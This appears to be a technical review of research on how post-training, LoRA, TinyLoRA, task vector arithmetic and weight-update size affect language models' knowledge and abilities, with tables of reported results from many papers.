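Models trained with LoRA had many intruder dimensions, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strong directions already in the weights, whereas LoRA added new ones. In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to 256 but not at rank 2,048. LoRA may add strong new directions because it has to achieve with a few directions what full fine-tuning spreads over thousands.

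The intruder dimensions also cause forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training, the models became much better at predicting pretraining text and lost very little skill at the new task. Low rank alone does not ensure that an update causes little forgetting, since with some choices of learning rate and α, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning did at almost the same accuracy.

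The toy update has rank two and its stronger piece has rank one, but both change the output for (1, 1) in the same way, so a test with only that input would give the same result for both. A benchmark also covers a limited set of inputs, and many updates of different ranks can give the same score on it. LoRA's results therefore show that a low-rank solution exists, which is consistent with the measured updates of fully fine-tuned models having nearly full rank.

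### Thirteen trainable numbers

Rank 1 is the smallest LoRA allows, but that still means millions of parameters in a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further down. Their method, TinyLoRA, computes the two strongest singular directions of each weight matrix and freezes them. It then allows only changes of this form:

```
ΔW = U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + ...) Vᵀ
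```

U and V hold the frozen output and input directions, and Σ holds their strengths. Each P is a fixed random two-by-two matrix, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so a whole model can have as few as one trained number.

Training 13 such numbers with RL on school mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent. SFT with the same two counts reached only 83 and 84 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that in SFT the model has to learn every detail of the example answers, relevant or not, while in RL the rewards indicate what matters for success.

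Some of the gain on GSM8K may come from how the model presents its answers rather than from better math. In a second experiment on harder problems, Morris and colleagues list a GSM8K score of 88.2 for the same untrained model, taken from another group's work. That is 12 points above the baseline in their first experiment, presumably because the two groups prompted the model and extracted its answers differently. The harder tests leave more room for real improvement. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six of them from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the gain from RL on all the weights, which reached 55.2. Training 196 numbers achieved 87 percent of that gain.

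Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each make 208 bits, the size of 26 characters of plain text. That is too little space to teach mathematics, so the model must already have had the methods for solving the problems. Morris and colleagues propose that the knowledge was already there and only the style had to change, for instance towards longer solutions. For this ability and these models, the result is about the strongest evidence one could get that the change was shallow. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to prove limits on how much worse a model will do on new problems than on its training problems. Such proofs are possible because an update that takes few bits to write down has little room to memorise the training problems.

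The result may depend on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues mention the suspicion that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. They tested only mathematical tasks and did not check whether the models' factual knowledge changed.

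TinyLoRA also complicates the claim by Zhu and colleagues that RL avoids a matrix's principal directions. In TinyLoRA, RL could change only how each matrix uses its two strongest directions, and training still worked. RL may avoid those directions when all the weights can change, but learning from rewards evidently doesn't require it.

### How many bits an adapter can store

An adapter that only strengthened existing abilities could not hold much new information. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much adapters can hold by training them on random sequences. They used random sequences because it is hard to separate what a model has memorised of ordinary text from what it could have guessed. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, which takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. If the trained model's predictions allow a sequence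 to be encoded in 300 bits, the model must have stored the other 404. Tan and colleagues added sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped rising.

They trained longest on a very small language model with 2.2 million weights.

| What they trained | Parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
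| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

A rank-16 adapter stored 86 percent as much information per parameter as full fine-tuning. MLP adapters stored 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of about the same size, and more than four times as much on Qwen2.5-0.5B. This fits the view that the MLP acts as a memory, and it fits Thinking Machines Lab's results on adapter placement. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the figures were still rising when training stopped.

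Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a network with random weights. At first the adapters stored very little, because the frozen network could not produce confident predictions. When training could also adjust a single number that scales the outputs, they stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on the pretrained network with the same change. None of the stored information came from pretraining, so a low-rank update can put new information into a model.

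How much of this capacity training uses depends on the method. Tan and colleagues put secret codes in the training data of a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, then trained it with either SFT or GRPO, a common RL method. With SFT, the adapter stored 92 percent of the information in the two-digit codes and 60 percent in the eight-digit codes, while with RL it stored none. Under RL, the model could learn a code only if it happened to guess it and got a reward, and even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of 1,536 guesses were right.

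On three-digit addition, both methods reached about 94 percent accuracy. SFT stored roughly 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and RL stored roughly 57. The adapter has 2.2 million parameters, so both methods used a tiny fraction of its capacity. RL stored some information here because the model already produced most of the right answers, and rewarding an answer reinforces all of it.

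### Does limited capacity protect facts?

The best argument for inferring safety from low rank is that a small adapter can store only a limited amount of information. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) supports this premise by loading an adapter of fixed rank with increasing amounts of new knowledge. It finds that capacity is finite and that a higher rank moves the saturation point. It also finds that low ranks are more efficient per parameter, while Tan and colleagues found the opposite. The two may be measuring different things, since a large adapter looks inefficient when there is too little data to fill it.

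For a rough idea of the limit, count a new fact as a choice among a million possible answers, which takes 20 bits.

| Adapter | Capacity | New facts at 20 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA, 13 parameters | at most 208 bits | 10 |
| Rank 1 on an 8-billion-parameter model | about 6 million bits | 300,000 |
| Rank 16 on a 7-billion-parameter model | about 80 million bits | 4 million |

These are upper limits, and training rarely gets near them. In the experiments with secret codes, the model retained only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number that appeared once in the training data, and 23.8 bits when the number appeared 16 times. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) counts facts more directly, treating each as a question-answer pair and testing whether the model answers correctly. This method has the advantage of using realistic facts, but it measures only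 the answers the model states.

The bound rules out storing an encyclopaedia in a rank-1 update, or almost any new factual content in 13 parameters. But it is too loose to matter for ordinary adapters, because a rank-16 adapter could hold more new facts than most instruction datasets contain.

In RL, the training signal limits learning more than the rank does. If rewards supply at most 320,000 bits, the model can learn at most about 16,000 facts of this size from them, whether training changes 13 parameters or all 8 billion. The results with secret codes suggest that the practical number is far lower, because the model must produce each fact before a reward can confirm it. This is some reason to expect RL to add few new facts, even if its updates had full rank.

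These limits don't apply to facts that the model already has. Changing those can take far less information than adding the same number of new ones. For example, an update could make a model process every mention of Austria as a mention of Australia. The update would take perhaps a few dozen bits to specify and might need only one direction in a few matrices, but the model would now be wrong about Austria's capital, rivers, neighbours and history.

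## What does adding and subtracting weight updates show?

When weight updates start from the same base model, researchers can often add two to get a model with both skills, subtract one to remove a skill, or shrink one to weaken its effect. This suggests that the updated models lie in one region of weight space, where changes made for different purposes interfere only a little with each other. These results are poor evidence that post-training leaves a model's factual knowledge unchanged, because subtracting an update can also make a model forget.

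### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the name "task vector" to the complete set of weight updates from one fine-tuning run. They write it as one long list of numbers, τ, and edit a model like this:

```
new weights = starting weights + λ × τ

negation:   use  -τ            to remove a behaviour
addition:   use  τ_A + τ_B     to combine two tasks
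analogy:    use  τ_C + (τ_B - τ_A)   when A is to B as C is to D
```

They choose the scaling factor λ by trying several values on held-out examples. Adding τ to the base model with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model.

To test negation, they tried to make GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, write less toxic text. They fine-tuned a copy on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They used a classifier to check 1,000 outputs from each version for toxicity. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

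| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Original plus a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less probable | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

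The subtraction removed about five sixths of the toxic outputs and barely affected ordinary prediction. The random vector had no effect, so the task vector's direction mattered, not just its size. Training directly against toxic comments also stopped the toxic outputs, but it made the model unusable.

The main test of addition used CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs and car models. When they added the task vectors for two tasks, the combined model kept an average of 98.9 percent of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models. With all eight vectors, the best combined model kept 91.2 percent.

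They used an analogy between Amazon and Yelp reviews to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews. They started with the task vector for labelled Amazon reviews, added the vector from training on raw Yelp text, and subtracted the one from training on raw Amazon text. With the smallest version of T5, a language model from Google, accuracy on Yelp rose from 88.6 to 89.9 percent, compared with 91.1 percent after training on labelled Yelp reviews. With the largest version they tested, it rose only from 95.0 to 95.1 percent.

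### Moving chat behaviour to another model

Post-training an assistant also produces a task vector. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) subtracted the weights of the Llama 2 base model from those of its chat version and called the difference a chat vector. Separately, they continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text. They then added the chat vector to this Chinese model, with no further training.

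GPT-4 rated the answers to 80 questions in Chinese on a scale from 0 to 10, with its own answers counting as 10.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Chinese model plus chat vector | 7.03 |
| Chinese model after SFT on about 80,000 Chinese examples | 6.13 |
| Chinese model after the same SFT, plus chat vector | 7.37 |
| Llama 2 chat model after the same Chinese pretraining and SFT | 6.46 |

The chat vector worked better than SFT here, although Meta made it without using the Chinese model. With a Chinese model from another group, SFT worked better than the chat vector (7.58 compared with 7.07), and the two together again worked best. Half of the chat vector scored only 4.61, much lower than all of it.

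These results fit the idea that post-training mostly changes how a model expresses what it knows. The Chinese model seems to provide the language and the knowledge, while the chat vector provides a way of answering. But if Meta's post-training had also changed some of the model's factual knowledge, the vector would include those changes too, and adding it might carry them over to the Chinese model.

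Huang and colleagues report that adding the chat vector did not cause catastrophic forgetting. They checked this partly with TMMLU+, a multiple-choice exam in Traditional Chinese that covers 66 subjects. This is some evidence against a broad loss of knowledge, but not against changes to individual facts.

### Dropping most of an update

Yu, Yu and colleagues (*Language Models are Super Mario*, 2023) found that many SFT models keep working after most of their weight update is removed at random. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), sets each entry of ΔW to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, about one entry in ten survives and becomes ten times as large.

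Suppose p is 0.5 and DARE drops the two entries of 0.1 from the toy update. The other two double from 0.3 to 0.6, so the update adds (0.6, 0.6) to the output for the input (1, 1), instead of (0.4, 0.4). If DARE had dropped the two entries of 0.3, the update would add (0.2, 0.2). The average over all possible random choices is exactly (0.4, 0.4).

Yu and colleagues prove that DARE preserves this average in any linear layer. But a developer chooses which entries to drop only once, so the result of that one random choice also has to be close to the average. It will be if many entries push the output in the same direction. If 4,096 entries contribute equally, dropping 90 percent of them and rescaling the rest typically changes their total by about 5 percent, and dropping 99 percent changes it by about 16 percent.

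Models lost little performance when DARE dropped 90 percent of the update, and a 70-billion-parameter model lost little even at 99 percent. Without rescaling, dropping just 30 or 40 percent noticeably reduced performance.

DARE deletes most of an update's entries but makes the update bigger overall. With p at 0.9, a tenth of the entries survive, each with 100 times its old energy, so the total energy grows tenfold and the relative update size grows by a factor of about 3.2. Most of that energy is random noise. A model probably still works after this only if its original update was very small. This fits the findings of Yu and colleagues that SFT usually changed individual weights by less than 0.002, while after continued pretraining the changes reached about 0.03 and DARE stopped working.

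Yu and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly unlocks abilities that the base model already has. An update's many redundant entries don't establish this. A new fact stored in one strong direction would be spread over many entries of the matrix, so DARE would preserve it about as well as it preserves a style of answering.

### Why the arithmetic can work

Calculus provides a simple explanation for very small updates. Multiplying each weight's change by the output's gradient for that weight, and adding up the results, gives a first-order approximation:

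```
output(x, base + τ)  ≈  output(x, base) + τ · gradient(x, base)
```

Where this approximation is accurate, adding two task vectors to the weights produces the sum of their separate effects. Halving a vector halves its effect, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

The approximation breaks down for larger updates because each layer of a network acts on the output of earlier layers. For example, a network might have only two weights, a and b, both equal to 1, and output a × b. Raising either weight by 0.1 gives 1.1. Raising both gives 1.21, while the approximation predicts 1.2. If both weights rise by 1, the output is 4, while the approximation predicts 3. So we expect small updates to add with less error than large ones. Consistent with this, Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from training with high learning rates combined less well.

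Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether the first-order approximation is enough to explain task arithmetic. They fine-tuned three CLIP models on the same eight tasks, then added the task vectors to the real networks and to their first-order approximations. For one model, adding all eight vectors raised average accuracy from 48.4 to 71.4 percent in the real network, but only to 57.1 percent in the approximation. Across the three models, the approximation captured between 38 and 52 percent of the gain, and the rest depended on nonlinear effects.

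They propose that task arithmetic needs a different property, weight disentanglement. For two tasks, it means:

```
output(x, base + τ_A + τ_B)  =  output(x, base + τ_A)   if x belongs to task A
                                output(x, base + τ_B)   if x belongs to task B
                                output(x, base)         if x belongs to neither
```

Disentanglement allows each vector to change the outputs for its own task in any way, as long as it doesn't change the outputs for other inputs. To measure it, the researchers counted how many predictions on one task changed when they added the other task's vector. Few predictions changed close to the pretrained weights, but many more did when the researchers scaled the vectors up beyond their original size.

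Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned one of the networks from random weights, the eight separate models, one per task, reached an average accuracy of 48.5 percent. Adding their task vectors produced a model with an average accuracy of only 5.5 percent, about the same as the untrained network.

Perfect disentanglement would protect facts outside the training task, because an update trained on one kind of input could not change the answers to any other. It would give much less protection when the update comes from training a general assistant. Instruction data covers nearly every subject, so most factual questions resemble inputs whose answers the update can change. The CLIP experiments measured interference between image datasets and did not test how chat training affects factual recall.

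Ilharco and colleagues suggest that interference is also low because task vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, or at right angles. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes addition as relying on tasks occupying roughly orthogonal parts of weight space. But orthogonal changes can still interact. In the two-weight example, the changes to a and b are exactly orthogonal, yet their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Two random vectors with millions of entries are also nearly orthogonal, so training doesn't have to do anything special to produce a low cosine.

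### The straight path from instruct model to base model

If two models lie in the same region of weight space, mixtures of their weights should also work. Wang tested this by replacing an instruct model's layers with mixtures of its own and the base model's:

```
W(α) = α × W_base + (1 - α) × W_instruct
```

Wang raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss, in nats, on about 12,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at each step. When the loss rises by one nat, the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7, on a geometric average.

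| Starting model | Largest rise in loss on the way to the base model |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.00 nats |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.75 |

For the first four models, the loss fell steadily as the weights moved toward the base model and ended 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower. For Llama-3.2-1B, which had the largest update of Wang's eight main pairs, the loss rose from 3.22 to 5.91 nats. The results were even worse for the two specialist models.

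These large rises are odd as evidence that the models lie in separate regions, because loss would normally be highest somewhere between two good models in separate regions. For Llama-3.2-1B, it is highest at the base end, where the mixture should simply be the base model. The specialists' losses also rise toward the base end, even though the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model predicts Wikipedia text well.

The most likely explanation is that Wang mixed only the layers and kept the rest of the starting model, including the embedding table. At the base end, the base model's layers would then be using another model's embedding table. If so, the large rises show that the parts of these models are not interchangeable, not that there is a barrier between the complete models. Wang's preprint is also inconsistent about this test, since its discussion section lists the measurement as future work.

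The flat results are easier to interpret. In four models, the base layers, the instruct layers and the mixtures between them all worked well with the instruct model's other parts. But 12,000 tokens can cover only a tiny share of the facts a model knows, so its knowledge of other facts could change without affecting the loss.

### Shrinking the whole update

Multiplying an assistant's update by a number below 1 moves the model partway back towards its base model. Altaf did this to Qwen3-0.6B, using a multiplier of about 0.75 on average, and compared the result with edits that shrink only the weak directions. Each version attempted all 1,319 GSM8K problems eight times. The score, pass@1, is the percentage of correct attempts.

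| Edit to the update | GSM8K pass@1 | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | – |
| Shrink the whole update to about 0.75 | 65.8 | +3.4 (2.4 to 4.5) |
| Halve the weak directions, cutoff from stable rank | 62.9 | +0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7) |
| Halve the weak directions, cutoff from effective rank | 63.1 | +0.7 (0.0 to 1.6) |

The first two edits leave the update at the same size, so shrinking the weak directions has no special benefit here. Shrinking all directions evenly worked better. This counts against the idea that an update consists of a few useful strong directions and weak ones that mainly interfere.

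Smaller updates aren't necessarily better. On 198 GPQA questions, shrinking the whole update lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, though the uncertainty range included no change. The chance that at least one of four answers was correct rose by 7.5 points, but Altaf cautions that one clear-looking gain among about thirty comparisons could be luck.

### Merging models trained with reinforcement learning

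Since RL updates are usually tiny, we might expect them to be the easiest to combine. Wu and colleagues, the authors of *Sparsity Curse*, found that they often combine badly. They merged pairs of RL models that share Qwen2.5-Math-7B as their base and tested them on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. One pair gave these results:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.0 | 71.5 |
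| First RL model | 87.3 | 72.5 |
| Second RL model | 90.8 | 80.1 |
| Average of the two models' weights | 82.4 | 63.0 |
| Both task vectors added to the base model | 78.7 | 54.3 |

Both merged models performed worse than the base model, although the RL models had each improved on it. Merging a mathematics model with a programming model did even more harm in relative terms. The programming model scored 36.6 percent on HumanEval, but averaging the two models' weights reduced this to 15.2 percent.

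Wu and colleagues also developed a method for merging RL models. When two updates push a weight in opposite directions, the method keeps the change to which the model's outputs are more sensitive. For the pair in the table, it raised the MATH score to 70.8, still slightly below the base model.

They blame the failures on the near-orthogonality of RL updates. But Ilharco and colleagues thought the same property made task vectors easy to combine, so orthogonality alone can't explain both results. SFT models don't always merge well either. Averaging two 7-billion-parameter SFT models gave 94.2 percent on GSM8K, well above both originals, but with two 1.5-billion-parameter SFT models, every merging method scored below the originals' average on MATH.

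Some of the apparent damage may come from how the merged models present their answers. In the same evaluation, the programming model scored 57.3 percent on MATH but only 4.8 percent on GSM8K, which is much easier. The scoring program probably failed to recognise many of the programming model's GSM8K answers, and it may have missed correct answers from the merged models too.

### Subtraction can remove what pretraining taught

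Huang and colleagues also cite a 2023 method by Daheim and colleagues that uses negation to reduce hallucination, which is when a model makes up information. The method subtracts the task vector of a "negative expert", presumably a model trained to hallucinate. Even if this works well, the model could be making fewer false statements either because it retrieves facts more accurately or because it makes fewer claims it can't support.

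The clearest evidence that subtracting a weight update can remove specific knowledge comes from CLIP. Ilharco and colleagues took the largest CLIP model in their study and subtracted the task vector for each of eight tasks in turn. Average accuracy on the target task fell from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. A random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left average accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9 percent.

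The model had learned to do these tasks in pretraining, and a single subtraction removed most of that ability while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Accuracy alone can't show whether the subtraction erased what the model had learned or only stopped the model from using it. Either way, performance on the tasks dropped even though the weights stayed in the region where updates combine neatly. The models made by subtracting a task's update lie on the same straight line through the pretrained model as the ones fine-tuned to do the task well, but on the opposite side.

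## Does a small weight update have only a small effect?

A small weight update can have a large effect. For most inputs, the relative change in a layer's output is about the same as the relative change in its weights, but for a few inputs it can be many times larger. Two updates with the same norm and the same singular values can also have very different effects. In one experiment, the real post-training update turned a base model into an assistant, while an equally large update with random directions destroyed most of the model's ability to do school mathematics.

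### The effect on one layer

A weight matrix W with d rows and d columns multiplies an input x, a list of d activations, to give the output Wx. Post-training adds a change ΔW to W, so the output becomes Wx + ΔWx. The relative change in the output is the length of ΔWx divided by the length of Wx, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The Frobenius norm of W, written ‖W‖, combines its responses to d perpendicular input directions. An input in a random direction draws on all of them about equally, so its output gets an average share of the energy, or one part in d:

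```
length of Wx     ≈  ‖W‖  × (length of x) / √d
length of ΔWx    ≈  ‖ΔW‖ × (length of x) / √d
relative change  ≈  ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖  =  ε
```

Here ε is the relative update size. An update of 1.5 percent, the average for Qwen2.5-7B, changes a typical output by about 1.5 percent. If the entries of ΔW are independent random numbers, the second line holds for any input chosen in advance.

A rank-one update responds to only one input direction. If x points exactly that way, it gets all of the update's energy:

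```
length of ΔWx    =  ‖ΔW‖ × (length of x)
relative change  ≈  ε × √d
```

Many models with 7 to 8 billion parameters have a width of 4,096, so √d is 64. At that width, the same 1.5 percent update produces a change 96 percent as long as the original output.

Real updates lie between these extremes. If an update has stable rank s, its strongest singular value is ‖ΔW‖ / √s, and an input along that direction changes by about ε × √(d/s). With ε at 1.5 percent and d at 4,096, this gives:

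| Shape of the update | Stable rank | Change along the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random entries | 1,024 | 3% |
| Stable rank 8% of the width | 328 | 5% |
| Sixteen equal directions | 16 | 24% |
| One direction | 1 | 96% |

At a fixed norm, concentrating an update makes it stronger on the inputs it targets and weaker on the rest. The mean squared change over d perpendicular inputs stays the same, at ε² for every update in the table. The rank-one update, for example, changes one output by 96 percent and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged, which gives a mean squared change of 0.96² / 4,096 = 0.015².

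An update is unlikely to align with a particular input by chance. *When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (2026) points out that in about a thousand dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular useful direction. The overlap is of order 1/√d, which cancels the factor of √d and leaves a change of about ε. Rank-one adapters that start from a random direction can fail to train for this reason.

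But the directions of a training update aren't random. At a single position in a text, the gradient of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix whose input direction is the vector of activations the weight matrix receives there. A plain gradient step adds up these rank-one matrices, so its input directions come from the activations produced by the training data. Adam rescales every entry separately, which weakens this link to the training data but probably doesn't remove it.

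Putting Altaf's averages for released models into the formula gives rough values for real updates:

| Update | Relative size | Stable rank, as a share of the maximum | Change along the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 0.4% | 0.012 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 1.2% | 0.051 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruct | 7.8% | 0.280 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 8.4% | 0.082 | 29% |
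| OLMo 2 1B, SFT stage | 9.8% | 0.080 | 35% |
| SmolLM2-360M, instruct | 7.6% | 0.039 | 38% |

The updates to Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M are almost the same size, but the SmolLM2-360M update is more than twice as strong along its strongest direction. The DPO update is about 1/25 the size of the SFT update to the same model, but about 1/9 as strong along its strongest direction.

These figures come from an illustrative calculation that treats every matrix as square and assumes that W gives x an output of average length. Real activations do not point in random directions, and pretraining adapted W to them. If x lies along one of W's strong directions, the original output is longer and the relative change is smaller. If W maps x to nearly zero, the relative change can be far above 96 percent. The calculation also ignores operations between the matrices, such as those that rescale activations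 to a standard size.

### How changes add up over layers

In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that the next layer reads. Suppose 32 layers each add an output of length 1, all in unrelated directions. The total has a length of √32, or about 5.7. Now suppose an update changes each layer's output by 5 percent:

```
changes in unrelated directions:   0.05 × √32  =  0.28   (5% of the total)
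changes in the same direction:     0.05 × 32   =  1.6    (28% of the total)
```

Training can produce changes that reinforce one another, because it adjusts all the layers at once to reduce the same loss. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. The researchers trained small sets of parameters, chosen either by a measure of importance or at random, and tracked how many of the model's 25 most probable next tokens changed. Both kinds of set changed the weights by a similar amount, but the selected sets changed the predictions much more than the random sets, which left them almost as they were. Most of the selected parameters were in the lower layers, but the predictions changed most in the later ones, and the researchers conclude that trained updates compound through the network. They contrast this with an earlier finding that later layers often correct a rank-one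 edit made by hand to an early layer.

Wang reports that the effects of per-layer changes grow at most linearly through the middle of a network. This limit still allows for changes that all point the same way.

Wang also tested instruct models without most of their update. To save memory, Wang ran base and instruct models in pairs that shared layers, so one model used the other's layers with its own embedding table and output stage. In five of the eight pairs, that model kept more than 94 percent of its score on each of four multiple-choice tests. This fits the idea that a small update does little on average, although base models often do well on such tests anyway.

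The size of the weight update was a poor predictor of how much test scores fell. The weights of the two versions of Llama-3.2-3B differ by 11 percent, but sharing all 28 layers lowered the score by no more than 6 percent on any test. The weights of the two versions of Mistral-7B differ by only 0.6 percent, the least of any pair, yet the model lost around 10 percent of its score on one test.

### An unchanged effective rank

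*Timber* (Wu et al.) bases its claim that post-training is superficial on the nearly unchanged effective rank of W, not on the size of ΔW. The evidence comes from matrices at the bottom, middle and top of the network in seven pairs of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with up to 30 billion parameters. One attention matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 both before and after post-training.

They present this as further support for the view that post-training mainly narrows what the base model can already do. Earlier evidence for this view is that instruct models solve more problems than their base models on the first attempt but often fewer when both get many attempts. Their edit, which moves the weak directions of ΔW partway back towards the base model, raised the average score on five tests in all seven models, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Since undoing part of the update helped, the base model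 plausibly still has useful abilities that post-training suppressed.

The gains are modest, however. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest average gain, and about four fifths of it came from a 6.7-point improvement on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Altaf found no measurable benefit from the edit on the smallest Qwen3 model.

Altaf reproduced Wu and colleagues' rank measurement, finding that post-training changed the effective rank of W by 0.13 percent in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06 percent in Qwen3-8B. But effective rank might barely change even if post-training changed the model drastically. By Weyl's inequality, adding ΔW to W changes each singular value of W by at most the largest singular value of ΔW. A small update therefore leaves W's large singular values almost unchanged.

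The weak singular values can change more in relative terms than the strong ones, so Altaf tested the effect directly on seven pairs of base and instruct models by adding to each base matrix a random matrix with the same norm as the real update. Neither the real nor the random updates changed the effective rank by more than 0.5 percent. He then tested some of the altered versions of Qwen3-0.6B, whose real update is 12.7 percent as large as the weights, on all 1,319 GSM8K problems.

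| Version of Qwen3-0.6B | Change in effective rank | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 59.5 |
| Base plus random update | 0.50% | 4.1 |
| Base plus a second random update | – | 4.8 |
| Base plus real singular values in random directions | 0.48% | 5.8 |
| Instruct (base plus real update) | 0.13% | 64.5 |
| Instruct plus random update | – | 11.9 |

The most informative control is the update with the real singular values. It differs from the real update only in its directions, so the two have the same norm, the same rank by every measure, and the same value for any other statistic computed from the singular values of ΔW. Yet the real update produced an assistant, and the control produced a broken model.

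Some of the damage was rambling, as between 29 and 59 percent of the altered base models' answers hit the length limit, compared with 5 percent for the unaltered model. But even among the answers that finished, only 7 to 8 percent were right, compared with 63 percent before the alteration.

The comparison with the instruct model also depends on each version using its own prompt format. When Altaf added the real update to the base model's matrices but kept the base model's prompt and embedding table, the score was only 19.9 percent, again with many unfinished answers. Of the finished answers, 42 percent were right, still far more than with a random update.

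A random update this large changes the output of every matrix by about 13 percent for nearly every input. The damage to ordinary text prediction was milder. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 18.1 to 33.1, so the model gave the correct next token about 45 percent less probability, on a geometric average. A solution to a mathematics problem can run to a hundred tokens or more, so moderate errors at each token could easily ruin it. The real update produced a working assistant but raised perplexity even further than the random ones, to 50.1, because assistants are worse at predicting plain web text.

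Altaf tested the damage on only one small model and one task, and random updates aren't always harmful. Ilharco and colleagues added a random vector to GPT-2 Large, and the model's toxicity and perplexity didn't change, perhaps because the vector was much smaller relative to the weights.

Altaf concludes only that an unchanged effective rank can't show whether post-training is deep. The real updates changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random ones did, which hints that Wu and colleagues may be right. Post-training seems to change the matrices in a more orderly way than noise does. But the difference appears only in comparison with a random baseline, and an orderly change could still alter what a model knows.

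### One weight out of billions

Changing a single weight can have a large effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting one particular weight to zero can leave a model unable to write coherent text and raise its perplexity about a thousandfold. Such weights, which they call super weights, produce rare, extremely large activations that later layers evidently depend on.

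Setting one weight to zero is a rank-one update, and usually a tiny one. Suppose the weight is 50 times the root-mean-square size of the weights in its matrix, which has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. (The factor of 50 is made up for illustration.)

```
one matrix, 45 million weights:      50 / √45,000,000     =  0.7%
whole model, 7 billion weights:      50 / √7,000,000,000  =  0.06%
```

Measured over the whole model, this is as small as the smallest of the RL updates that Shiromani measured.

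Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by setting the weights to zero at the positions Yu and colleagues published. Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B, and from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. On ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice school science questions, OLMo-1B's accuracy fell from 61 to 27 percent, close to guessing. OLMo-7B's fell from 73 to 61 percent, so a model can lose the ability to write text and still do fairly well at choosing between fixed answers.

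In five other models, removing weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect, so a large weight isn't necessarily critical. But these models might still have super weights elsewhere, since the weights removed were chosen by a different method.

Post-training makes small changes to weights instead of deleting them, so the same researchers' training experiments resemble it more closely. They trained chosen weights of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy questions and froze the rest. Most of the largest weights are in the last of the three MLP matrices in each layer, so for comparison they also trained randomly selected weights and a LoRA adapter in those matrices.

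| What they trained in OLMo-1B | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% |
| The 100 largest weights | 25.3% |
| The 4,096 largest weights | 26.3% |
| 4,096 random weights in the MLP matrices | 64.2% |
| Rank-8 LoRA on the MLP matrices | about 69% |

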